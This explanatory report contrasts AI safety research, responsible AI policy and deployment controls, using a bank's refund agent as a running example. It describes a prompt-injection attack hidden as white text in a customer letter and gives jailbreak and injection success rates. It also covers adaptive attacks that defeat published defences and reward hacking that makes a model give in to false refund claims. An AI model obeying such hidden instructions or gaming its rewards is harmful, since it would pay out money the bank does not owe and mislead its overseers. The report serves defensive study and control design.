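# How AI safety research, responsible AI policy and deployment controls relate

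## What are the three kinds of work, and what does each act on?

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, summarise research and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These systems can cause harm when they malfunction or when people deliberately misuse them. Three kinds of work try to prevent this. AI safety research studies how AI models behave and looks for ways to measure and change that behaviour to prevent serious harm. Responsible AI policy is the set of rules, thresholds, reviews and assigned duties that an organisation or government uses to govern AI. Deployment controls are engineered measures around a model in use, such as filters, permissions, monitoring and a way to shut it off.

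Safety research acts on a model's behaviour, responsible AI policy on an organisation's decisions, and deployment controls on a running system. It helps to classify a piece of work by what it changes. Successful safety research changes how a model behaves or what people know about its behaviour. A new policy changes who may decide what, and on what evidence. A new control can change what a system does without changing the model or the organisation's structure, for example by blocking a payment that the system would have made the day before.

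Take a bank, the example used from here on. The bank runs a customer-service agent, a program that reads a customer's message, looks up the account, writes an answer and can issue refunds. The bank did not train the model that does the reading and writing. It bought the use of one from a developer, the organisation that trained it, and the developer keeps the model on its own computers and updates it from time to time. One task of each kind might look like this:

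- **Safety research.** The developer's researchers measure how often the model gives in when a customer insists, falsely, that an employee promised a refund. They then train it to give in less often.
- **Policy.** The bank's managers decide that the agent may refund up to £100 on its own, that an employee must approve anything larger, and which manager answers for mistakes.
- **Deployment control.** The bank's engineers add a check to the payment software that rejects any refund above £100 unless an employee has approved it.

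The check enforces the £100 limit even when a customer has completely fooled the model. But it does not make the model harder to fool, so a customer who persuades the agent to pay £90 that the bank does not owe will still get the money. The researchers' training makes such mistakes rarer for every company that uses the model, even if the researchers don't know about the £100 limit. The managers' decision does not stop any payments until somebody builds the check.

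### The model and the system

All of this depends on the distinction between a model and the software around it, which people ignore in everyday speech. When a model produces some text and other software moves the money for a refund, people say that "the AI" issued it.

A model is a trained neural network, a web of simple connected calculations. Developers train it by running large amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs improve. The weights usually stay fixed once training ends. By itself, a language model only predicts what text comes after an input text. It needs a system around it to do anything for a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines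 several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

The line is less clear in official documents than that pair suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched academic papers, laws and technical standards for definitions. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and only 43 of an AI model, many of which merely described the model as some part of a system. Their own proposal is a test that an engineer can apply to one component at a time. A component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters (the weights and similar learned numbers), together with the architecture needed to run them. Everything else belongs to the system. Applied to the bank's agent, the test gives these answers:

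| Component | In the bank's agent | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The network that the developer trained | Yes |
| Adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to the network | An add-on trained on the bank's past correspondence | Yes |
| System prompt, the standing instructions sent with every message | "Be polite; never discuss other customers" | No |
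| Retrieval database | The fee schedule that the agent looks things up in | No |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | A check for abusive messages | In some cases |

Filters are the hardest row to classify. Many are classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI models that label requests or answers as allowed or not, so they have their own trained parameters. Sun and colleagues therefore allow that some filters count as part of a model, but elsewhere in the same paper they class output filters as system-level components. The simplest solution is to treat a trained filter as a second model inside the system. It is a deployment control because it works without changing the first model's weights. Sun and colleagues also leave open whether the tools an agent can use belong to the system. In this report, the tools are part of the system, and so are the people who operate it, because the bank can change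 both without changing the weights.

A criminal case in Shanghai shows why the distinction between a model and the system built around it can matter. In September 2025 a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the model could already write sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at how the developers had changed the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction. The model may well have been able to produce such content from the start, but the court treated these choices as evidence that the developers had meant to draw it out.

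Developers' own documents have shifted in the same direction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also describes product-level safety filtering. A buyer such as the bank therefore cannot tell from a document's title whether its test results describe the model alone or the model with the developer's filters on.

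### Upstream and downstream safety

Even with a full set of test results for the model, the bank would not know whether its refund agent is safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why by distinguishing downstream safety from upstream safety. Downstream safety is the older tradition, an engineering discipline that grew up around spaceflight and military equipment from about 1950. It assesses a product in its context of use. Upstream safety is the newer work on general-purpose models. It assesses what a model can do before anyone has settled on a use, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this work takes place under frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish the tests and safeguards that apply as their models grow more capable.

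Their main illustration is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply on contact and take particular care over the integrity of its control software. If the same robot goes to a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff. The most important control there may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. A safety assessment of the hardware alone would miss these measures. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop reached a similar view, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). In their example, a robot spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

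The two traditions also use different reasoning. A downstream engineer starts from a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. The engineer works back to the failures that could cause it, down to a single sticking valve, then adds controls until the risk is acceptable. For the bank's agent, the hazards might include a refund paid to the wrong person and account details shown to a stranger. Upstream teams have no such starting point, because nobody has yet said what the model is for. They test its capabilities, have experts attack it to find weaknesses, and feed the findings back into training.

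Car makers have a standard that allows engineers to assess a component once for every possible use, but McDermid and colleagues are wary of it from experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that could be fitted at each wheel, on the rear axle alone, or in several other arrangements. Because the analysis wasn't for a particular vehicle, it had to cover all of these arrangements, which turned out to be harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

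McDermid and colleagues also compare the traditions numerically. Some industries aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation. In tests, jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a system's safeguards, succeeded tens of percent of the time. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on hours of ordinary operation and the other on deliberate attempts to break the system. They say that whether the gap matters depends on the use. A jailbreak that gets the bank's agent to write a rude poem would embarrass the bank, but one that gets it to release refunds would lose the bank money each time it worked.

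Upstream work is no less important, because some dangers belong to no single application. A bank, for example, cannot find out whether its supplier's model could help design a pathogen. McDermid and colleagues compare such dangers to a jet engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, damaging parts of the aircraft that engineers would otherwise analyse separately. Downstream work also depends on upstream work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that applications often rest on another company's model, which can change outside the application owner's control. A bank that tests its agent thoroughly in March may therefore be running a different model in April.

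Whether work is upstream or downstream does not determine which of the three kinds it is. A developer that blocks requests for weapons instructions from all its customers is applying a deployment control upstream. If the bank pays for extra training on its own correspondence, it changes the weights for an entirely downstream purpose.

### Disputes over the names

Other writers use the same words for different things, and sometimes the choice of word is part of an argument. The meaning of "responsible AI" varies the most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it for all efforts to develop and deploy AI safely, ethically and for the benefit of society. They include two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics. The first has mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's capabilities, while the second has long dealt with injustice and with harms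 that have already happened. They sorted 3,555 papers from the two fields by how much each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4% as disengaged. A language model did the scoring, and a technical paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score, so the figure is better evidence that the fields rarely mention each other than that they are hostile to each other.

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) likewise makes safety one of several goals within responsible AI. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) also uses "responsible AI" in this broad sense, and calls it an "upstream" approach because it acts while a technology is still in development. McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" differently.

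In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, written in the week of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) proposed replacing the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". Ng argued that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is neither safe nor unsafe. Nobody speaks of "laptop safety", because the harm depends on what a person does with the laptop. Ng allowed that an airplane is different, since a badly built one is dangerous even with a skilled pilot. The proposal therefore assumes that models are more like laptops than airplanes. The bank's agent fits either comparison. If the model gives in to false claims wherever a company installs it, it seems badly built, but the bank chose to let it pay out money.

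Companies that sell AI products often mean something narrower by "responsible AI". In TechTarget's *The AI market does not understand AI safety*, Stuart Battersby of the testing firm Chatterbox Labs says that the phrase often refers to governance: policies, principles, and who has to sign off a project. He contrasts this with AI safety, which examines whether a system produces harmful content and whether its protective layers are adequate. His firm sells safety testing and gains from this distinction, but the distinction is still useful because a buyer can mistake a completed approval process for a tested product.

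The meaning of "AI safety" is no more settled. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits it to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, whereas Bengio and colleagues include malicious misuse as well as malfunction. If a customer tricks the bank's agent into a refund, that is a safety failure under the second definition but not the first. Singhal argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) that most of what frontier safety frameworks deliver is security rather than safety. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, with society's values determining what is tolerable, whereas the frameworks, on Singhal's account, enforce limits that the developer set for its own model. In 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

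The term "deployment controls" can also cover changes to the model itself. Google DeepMind's early framework, as McDermid and colleagues summarise it, used the term for both filters and safety fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights.

This report defines each kind of work by what it acts on. "AI safety research" is anything that studies or changes a model's behaviour through its weights or training, whatever the department that does it is called. "Responsible AI policy" means roughly what vendors call governance, extended to governments, and excludes the research. "Deployment controls" are only what engineers put around the weights, so fine-tuning is not included. "Safety" on its own has the broad meaning used by Bengio and colleagues, which includes misuse.

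## Who does each kind of work, what do they hand over, and where do the borders blur?

The bank's refund agent creates work for people in several professions, who work at different speeds and accept different kinds of proof. The table shows the usual arrangement, although in a small company one person may do two or all three jobs.

| | AI safety research | Responsible AI policy | Deployment controls |
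|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A model's behaviour, and what people know about it | An organisation's decisions | A running system |
| **Usual owner** | Research teams at developers, universities and public institutes | Legal, privacy, compliance and risk staff with senior managers; in government, legislators and regulators | Product, security and platform engineers, at the developer or the deployer |
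| **Deliverable** | Paper, evaluation, training method, retrained model | Framework, impact assessment, threshold, sign-off | Filter, permission, log, off switch, incident runbook |
| **Standard of evidence** | An experiment that others can repeat | A written record of who approved what, and why | Tests and logs from the configuration now in use |
| **Pace of work** | Weeks to years | Months to years | Minutes to weeks |
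| **Typical failure** | A result that holds in the test setting but not in the product | A rule that nobody turns into working software | A filter that stops known attacks, misses new ones or blocks honest customers |

### What each kind of work hands over

An evaluation is a repeatable test of how a model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's tool Petri. An AI agent called the auditor builds a realistic setting with tools and runs the model through long exchanges in it. Other language models score the transcripts for behaviour such as power-seeking, and people review the most worrying ones. Anthropic used Petri in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in its own testing. The scores don't settle whether anyone should release the model.

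That decision belongs to policy. Before launching its agent, the bank might write an impact assessment that records whom a wrong refund or a leaked account detail could hurt, what protects them, and which manager accepts the remaining risk. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for an explicit go/no-go approval that includes a review of the risk thresholds.

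Engineers hand over running software, or a procedure for people to follow when something goes wrong. For *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a safety system for small language models that companies run on their own machines. The system decides whether to accept each request, which handling rules apply, whether the company's documents contain enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. It logs every decision with the rule and evidence behind it, so somebody can later check why it released an answer.

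In one experiment, all the filters stayed in place but the final check no longer received the retrieved evidence. The accuracy of the release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the connections between filters as well as the filters, which a company can easily overlook if it buys each filter from a different supplier.

An incident runbook lists the steps to take when a system misbehaves. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes a "containment ladder" that first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts the agent off from sensitive resources, and permanently shuts it down only in critical cases. For the bank, this might mean capping refunds per hour, then blocking the payment tool, then switching the agent off.

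The work often goes wrong when one group hands it to another. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing this work in companies, using "responsible AI" in the broad sense that includes fairness, privacy and safety. Researchers had built software toolkits to measure whether a model treats groups of people fairly. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their case, then used the results to argue that the model was fair. In another, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although other columns can carry much the same information.

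On the policy side, by contrast, many product managers and compliance professionals in interview studies published between 2021 and 2024 felt unprepared to express governance goals in terms that engineers could implement.

### Two research communities

Researchers are also divided. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often people in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers and built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

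In this network, 83.1% of ties joined two people from the same community. If specialists from two groups of these sizes paired up at random, about half would. Chains of co-authors also linked the two communities less often than chance would predict, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Their claim that a few well-connected people connect the two fields has weaker support. The best-connected 1% of authors carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities, but they still carried 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration does not depend on the labels.

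The 83.1% figure is best read as describing only people whom the method could place on one side. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used keywords from both lists, and the study classes them as "mixed". If about half of these authors are not specialists, it is hard to see how 83.1% of all ties could join two specialists. The study also leaves out journals and preprints, and co-authorship does not show who reads or cites whom.

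Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who got the 95.4% "disengaged" figure by analysing 3,555 papers, also compared what the two fields work on. The 1,775 ethics papers came from two conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an existing collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two authors labelled the risks and remedies in each paper, using only its title and abstract.

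They found that AI ethics and AI safety research share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but often approach them differently. For example, ethics researchers have asked whether people affected by an opaque model's decision get an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers have tried to trace the mechanism inside the network so they can monitor or control it. Technical work on robustness rarely connects the two fields. None of the 59 papers that did most to join them dealt with resistance to attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that did not engage with the other field.

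Nobody independently checked the study's labels for risks and remedies. The choice of sources also divided the data into two camps from the start, and the study excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to bring social science into the safety field.

The two findings are compatible because one study measures who works with whom and the other examines what they work on. Two groups can both study jailbreaks without sharing an author. Neither study covers engineering teams. The people who build payment checks and filters rarely publish at these conferences, and neither do the compliance staff who approve a launch. Even if the two research communities merged, their results might still not reach the bank's software.

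### Who holds the jobs inside companies

Surveys of company staff fill part of this gap, mostly on the policy side. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) found in its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, as were over 85% of those that used AI. Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and IAPP found no clear best practice for where an AI governance team belongs. In later IAPP research, which the trade publication AdExchanger reported in 2026, 67% of respondents said the privacy function had primary responsibility for AI governance.

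That last figure probably overstates the role of privacy teams, because IAPP's members are largely privacy professionals and it often surveys them, as it did for its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025). Still, if privacy teams are taking on AI, they are doing it with fewer people. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for *State of Privacy 2026* and found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier.

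Interviews give a better picture of how the work has changed. According to Deng and colleagues, fairness testing before about 2022 often depended on individual volunteers, and some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". Since then, companies have created specialist jobs, such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, and cross-department steering committees. Designers and programme managers often do the coordinating. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development, and it remains unclear who is responsible for the documentation. The evidence is also heavily Western, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

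Developers of the most capable models are often no clearer about who is in charge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks, and nine got 25% or less on risk ownership. Only Microsoft's explicitly named risk owners, by delegating authority to designated senior executives. Anthropic's created a Responsible Scaling Officer but did not specify whether this person owns all AI risks or advises the people who do. Only G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had a dedicated management committee for risk, made up of its general counsel, its head of technology risk and two responsible AI executives. The scores cover only published documents, so a company with good but unpublished internal arrangements would still score badly.

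### How duties divide along the supply chain

The bank's agent depends on several companies, so the division of labour inside any one of them is only part of the picture. The Singapore Consensus, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, came out in July 2026 with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task needs. Under each principle, Casper and Mindermann list what different parties should do:

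- **Model developers** train the model.
- **Agent developers** build the software that turns a model into an agent.
- **Deployers** put the agent to use.
- **Cloud platforms** supply the computers it runs on.

Agent developers and deployers have duties under all ten principles, cloud platforms under four and model developers under two. The companion report deliberately leaves out risks that come from the model itself unless acting as an agent makes them worse, so the low count for model developers doesn't mean that training matters little. A bank that builds its own agent around a bought model has the duties of both an agent developer and a deployer.

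Traceable identity is the principle that people should be able to tell which agent did what and on whose authority. Applying it requires four parties to work together. The model developer announces important changes to the model. The agent developer builds the credentials that prove who authorised the agent. The bank manages those credentials and has them confirmed again when the model changes. The cloud platform ties them to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. If each does its part, the bank will know in April that the model has changed since it was tested in March.

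The party responsible for a control can differ from one product to another. OpenAI runs its Codex coding agents in isolated environments, with network access off by default. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, may run directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions. Huawei Cloud warns that an attacker who takes over such an agent gains full control of the machine. A company that installs OpenClaw has to arrange for itself the isolation that OpenAI supplies with Codex.

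Casper and Mindermann count open-source projects among the parties that share responsibility, but none of the ten lists includes separate duties for them. In practice, deployers end up doing much of the work, though they may have chosen open-source software because they lack the money or staff to build an agent.

### Duties without a clear owner

Some shared duties fall to whoever is in a certain position. If an agent damages customer records, for example, whoever controls the environment it runs in should reverse the damage. Casper and Mindermann say this may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both. A bank that doesn't assign this duty in its contract may find out only after an incident that nobody kept a usable backup.

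Several other duties are at least as unclear:

- **Joining up records.** When agents from different organisations work together, whoever operates the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent. If the bank's agent asks a retailer's agent to confirm a return, each company may run its own coordinating software.
- **Testing agents together.** Agents that are safe alone can fail in combination, but commercial secrecy makes it harder for their developers to test them jointly.
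- **Checking connections.** Current practice leaves configuration errors and risky links to outside tools partly unaddressed.
- **Ending old permissions.** An agent may outlive the session in which a person authorised it. Companies need to decide whether its credentials then expire, transfer or require fresh approval.
- **Retiring agents.** Somebody has to revoke credentials, stop background tasks and preserve the records. The ten principles don't cover this stage.

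Companies may not acknowledge a risk even when experts agree that they are responsible for it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. The researchers defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The experts placed most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable.

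*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, compared these judgements with public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Companies in the roles that experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend.

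They also estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. This figure and IAPP's 77% of organisations working on AI governance may differ partly because a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and because IAPP's surveys tend to reach people who already work in governance. Several leading developers are missing from the 200 because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

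### Border cases

Some tasks are hard to assign because they draw on more than one of the three kinds of work. The entries for red teaming and evaluations follow Casper and Mindermann's division of duties where they give one. The rest are based on who can normally make the change.

| Task or object | Who usually decides | Who builds it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Managers decide when it must happen and which findings delay a launch | Researchers attack the model; security engineers attack the system | Each party repeats the attacks on its own part after changes |
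| Evaluation | Researchers choose what to measure; managers set the pass mark | Research teams, agent developers or outside evaluators | The team that built it, as models improve |
| System prompt | Product managers, sometimes with legal staff | Engineers at the developer or deployer | The same engineers |
| Model constitution | Senior staff at the model developer | Researchers who turn the text into training | The model developer, as it trains new versions |
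| Classifier | Policy staff write the rule; the deployer may set how strictly it applies | Researchers or machine-learning engineers | Engineers who run it and watch its errors |

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The model developer attacks the model before release, the agent developer attacks the whole agent, and the bank attacks its connections to the payment software. The work is safety research if a successful attack leads to new training, and part of running a deployment control if it leads the bank to repair a permission. Policy staff may need the skill too, and IAPP expects red teaming to become increasingly necessary in AI governance.

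An evaluation's role changes when someone attaches a consequence to its score. Suppose a test finds that a bank's AI agent accepts 4% of customers' false claims about promised refunds. That measurement is research, and a rule that the bank will not launch the agent if the rate is above 2% is policy. The test becomes a deployment control if the bank's engineers run it automatically whenever the supplier changes the model, and switch the agent off if it fails.

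The system prompt is a deployment control, though it resembles policy because it consists of written instructions. It is a weak control because an instruction never to discuss other customers works only if the model follows it, whereas the £100 check works whatever the model does. An engineer can also rewrite a prompt in a minute, so a bank that wants its legal staff to approve the wording has to build that approval into its software process.

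A model constitution sets out the values and priorities a developer wants a model to have. It reads like policy, but it takes effect when the developer uses it in training, so applying it counts as safety research. The bank can add its own instructions but cannot retrain its supplier's model to follow a different constitution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the safety and ethics communities meet most directly on questions about a model's values. Some of the papers that join the two fields start from a safety method, such as training on a constitution, and discuss whose values the model should follow.

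A classifier involves all three kinds of work because it is a trained model, engineers run it, and it enforces a written rule. Zhou and colleagues used a ready-made classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect attempts to manipulate their system, and combined it with rules that the deployer controls. Their system first compares each request with a list of harmless patterns and lets in any request that matches, even if the classifier would have flagged it. If a customer disguises an attack as a question about opening hours and it matches the list, retraining the classifier will not help, so whoever maintains the list has to fix it.

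## What can be built into a model, and what has to be built around it?

Suppose a customer asks the bank to return a £40 fee and attaches a letter. The letter contains, in white type on a white background, an instruction for the agent to refund £5,000. A person would not see it, but the agent's software extracts all the text, so the model receives the instruction with the rest of the letter. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads divert it from its task.

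The developer can train the model to ignore such instructions most of the time. The bank cannot change the weights, but it can build a system in which no money moves even if the model obeys the instruction. Both have several methods available, and some give much firmer guarantees than others.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep unwanted knowledge out of a model by filtering the text before training. The developer trains a classifier to recognise the unwanted subject, deletes the text that the classifier flags and trains the model on the rest.

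In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a finer version of data filtering. They removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words), so a history article with one paragraph on surgery would lose only the medical words. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too small to do anything dangerous, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and checked that the models still learned biology.

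On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and they did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Rathi and Radford also calculated that a model trained on unfiltered text would match the filtered model at predicting medical writing with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead of tokens, the figure was about 1/30. Filtering also worked better as the models got larger.

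Researchers test whether the gap in knowledge lasts by trying to teach the subject back through fine-tuning. Token filtering was ten times more robust to this than a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Medicine is only a proxy, but Casper and Mindermann report that O'Brien and colleagues had already found a similar advantage with real text on biological hazards.

Filtering fails when the classifier misses too much. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that the developer has to find nearly all the text that gives rise to an ability. A model may also work out harmful information from harmless sources. If the ability survives, the developer has to pay for training again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *Second Key Update* that filtering seems to work better against complex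 abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

None of this helps the bank with the letter. Its agent has to understand refunds, so there is no dangerous subject to leave out.

### Training on human or AI feedback

After the first round of training, developers shape how a model uses what it has learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because it can score far more answers than people could. The developer adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score higher. In versions that use AI feedback, a model rates the answers, or the main model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the developer's constitution.

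Feedback training changes how likely the model is to give each answer. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing an ability from removing it, and feedback training at best suppresses it. The model can still produce the unwanted answer, and a jailbreak or further training may bring it out.

Developers test the trained model by counting how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones that look similar. Training can fail on either measure. The ratings may be inconsistent or incomplete, and the main model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the people rating answers tended to prefer agreeable ones, the model might learn to give in to customers who insist on a refund.

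A model's good score on chat tests may also not carry over to an agent built on it. Casper and Mindermann note that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. A bank that relies on the developer's chat tests could therefore overestimate how safe its refund agent is.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the guarantees from this kind of training as statistical rather than formal. The training examples cover a tiny part of what people might type. A developer whose model behaved well in 99% of tests still can't be sure that it will respond well to the next customer's message.

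### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, people or programs attack the model, the developer trains it to resist the attacks that worked, and the cycle repeats. Mathematically, this is a "min-max" problem in which the attacker searches for the most harmful input and the developer searches for the weights that minimize that worst-case harm. But the developer can only train against attacks that its own attacker finds. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, even minor changes to an attack's setup can defeat a model trained this way.

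A fair test therefore needs new attacks. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks against 19 AI products. Bengio and colleagues found that the success rates developers reported for prompt injection had fallen slightly by late 2025, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Casper and Mindermann agree that attackers consistently get past these defences, but add that doing so now takes much more effort because of developers' work.

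Prompt injection succeeds much more often when an attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) on coding tasks. Injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time, so some tasks were probably much better protected than others. Even so, an attacker with a hundred attempts, which cost almost nothing to make, got through more often than not.

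### Removing knowledge after training

Machine unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted knowledge and a "retain set" of other material. The developer then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the forget set without getting much worse on the retain set.

Asking the model questions about the forgotten subject is only a partial test, because knowledge can stay in the weights without showing up in answers. Researchers also fine-tune the model a little to see if the subject comes back, and it often does. Rathi and Radford write that current methods fail after a few steps of such training. Casper and Mindermann write that methods designed to resist this retraining have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

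*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead leaves the knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker appears at the start of its answer. The software that runs the model adds the marker, perhaps for an approved laboratory. Users can't write in that position, and the model still refuses if they paste the marker into a question. This protection is trained into the model, but it fails if the software lets users control the start of the answer.

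### Controls that judge and controls that enforce

The bank has to leave most of this work to its supplier, but it can add controls around the model. Some of these controls judge content and can be wrong, while others enforce a fixed limit whatever the model outputs.

Classifiers score each request or answer for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold engineers choose. With a lower threshold, the system stops more attacks but also refuses more honest customers.

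Good classifiers now need little extra computing and rarely block ordinary requests. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which look for help with chemical weapons and similar dangers, refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) checks every exchange with a linear probe, a detector that needs very little computing, and uses a larger classifier as a second stage. It refused 0.05% of real requests, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. Testers did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to make the model answer all eight test questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

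A classifier like this would let the bank's letter through, because asking for a refund has nothing to do with weapons. The bank would need one trained to spot hidden instructions, but such defences have a poor record. Narisetty and colleagues summarise a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. One of the twelve was spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.

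Databases once had a similar weakness, and the fix helps explain why detection is so hard. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and some sites ran them. Programmers largely solved this by writing the command first and inserting the customer's text afterwards, purely as data, which is possible because database languages have a strict grammar. English has no such grammar, and a language model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's letter as one stream of text.

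The £100 check avoids the problem because it depends only on the amount and the record of approval, not on what the letter means. In computer security, this kind of component is called a reference monitor. The engineer James Anderson set out its requirements in 1972: every action must pass through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

If the bank meets those requirements, it can be sure that the agent will never make a single refund above £100 without approval. But the check does not cover any "goodwill credits" the agent can issue through another tool, and it allows fifty refunds of £100, which come to £5,000. To prevent both, the bank would need to cover every way the agent can pay out money and limit the total each customer can receive in a day.

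Other controls follow the same logic:

- **Least-privilege permissions** limit what the agent can reach. The bank can give it credentials that open only the account of the customer it is talking to, and only for that conversation. A hidden instruction to read out somebody else's balance then fails even if the model obeys.
- **Sandboxes** are closed-off computing environments. An agent that runs code in one can't change files elsewhere or send data out. Anthropic's engineers argue that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access, because an agent that someone has taken over can use one to escape limits on the other. But the payment tool has to work from inside the sandbox, so a sandbox does not prevent a bad refund.
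- **Fixed rules on actions** set conditions on each tool the agent uses. As well as the £100 limit, the bank might require every refund to match a charge on the account.

Engineers can still write the wrong rule or leave an action out of the rules. But a correct rule, unlike a model, gives the same result on an attacker's hundredth try as on the first.

### People, logs and off switches

Human approval is different because it depends on a person's judgement. Users of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had to confirm actions with real-world effects and watch while the agent worked on sensitive sites such as email. They could not use it for some high-risk tasks.

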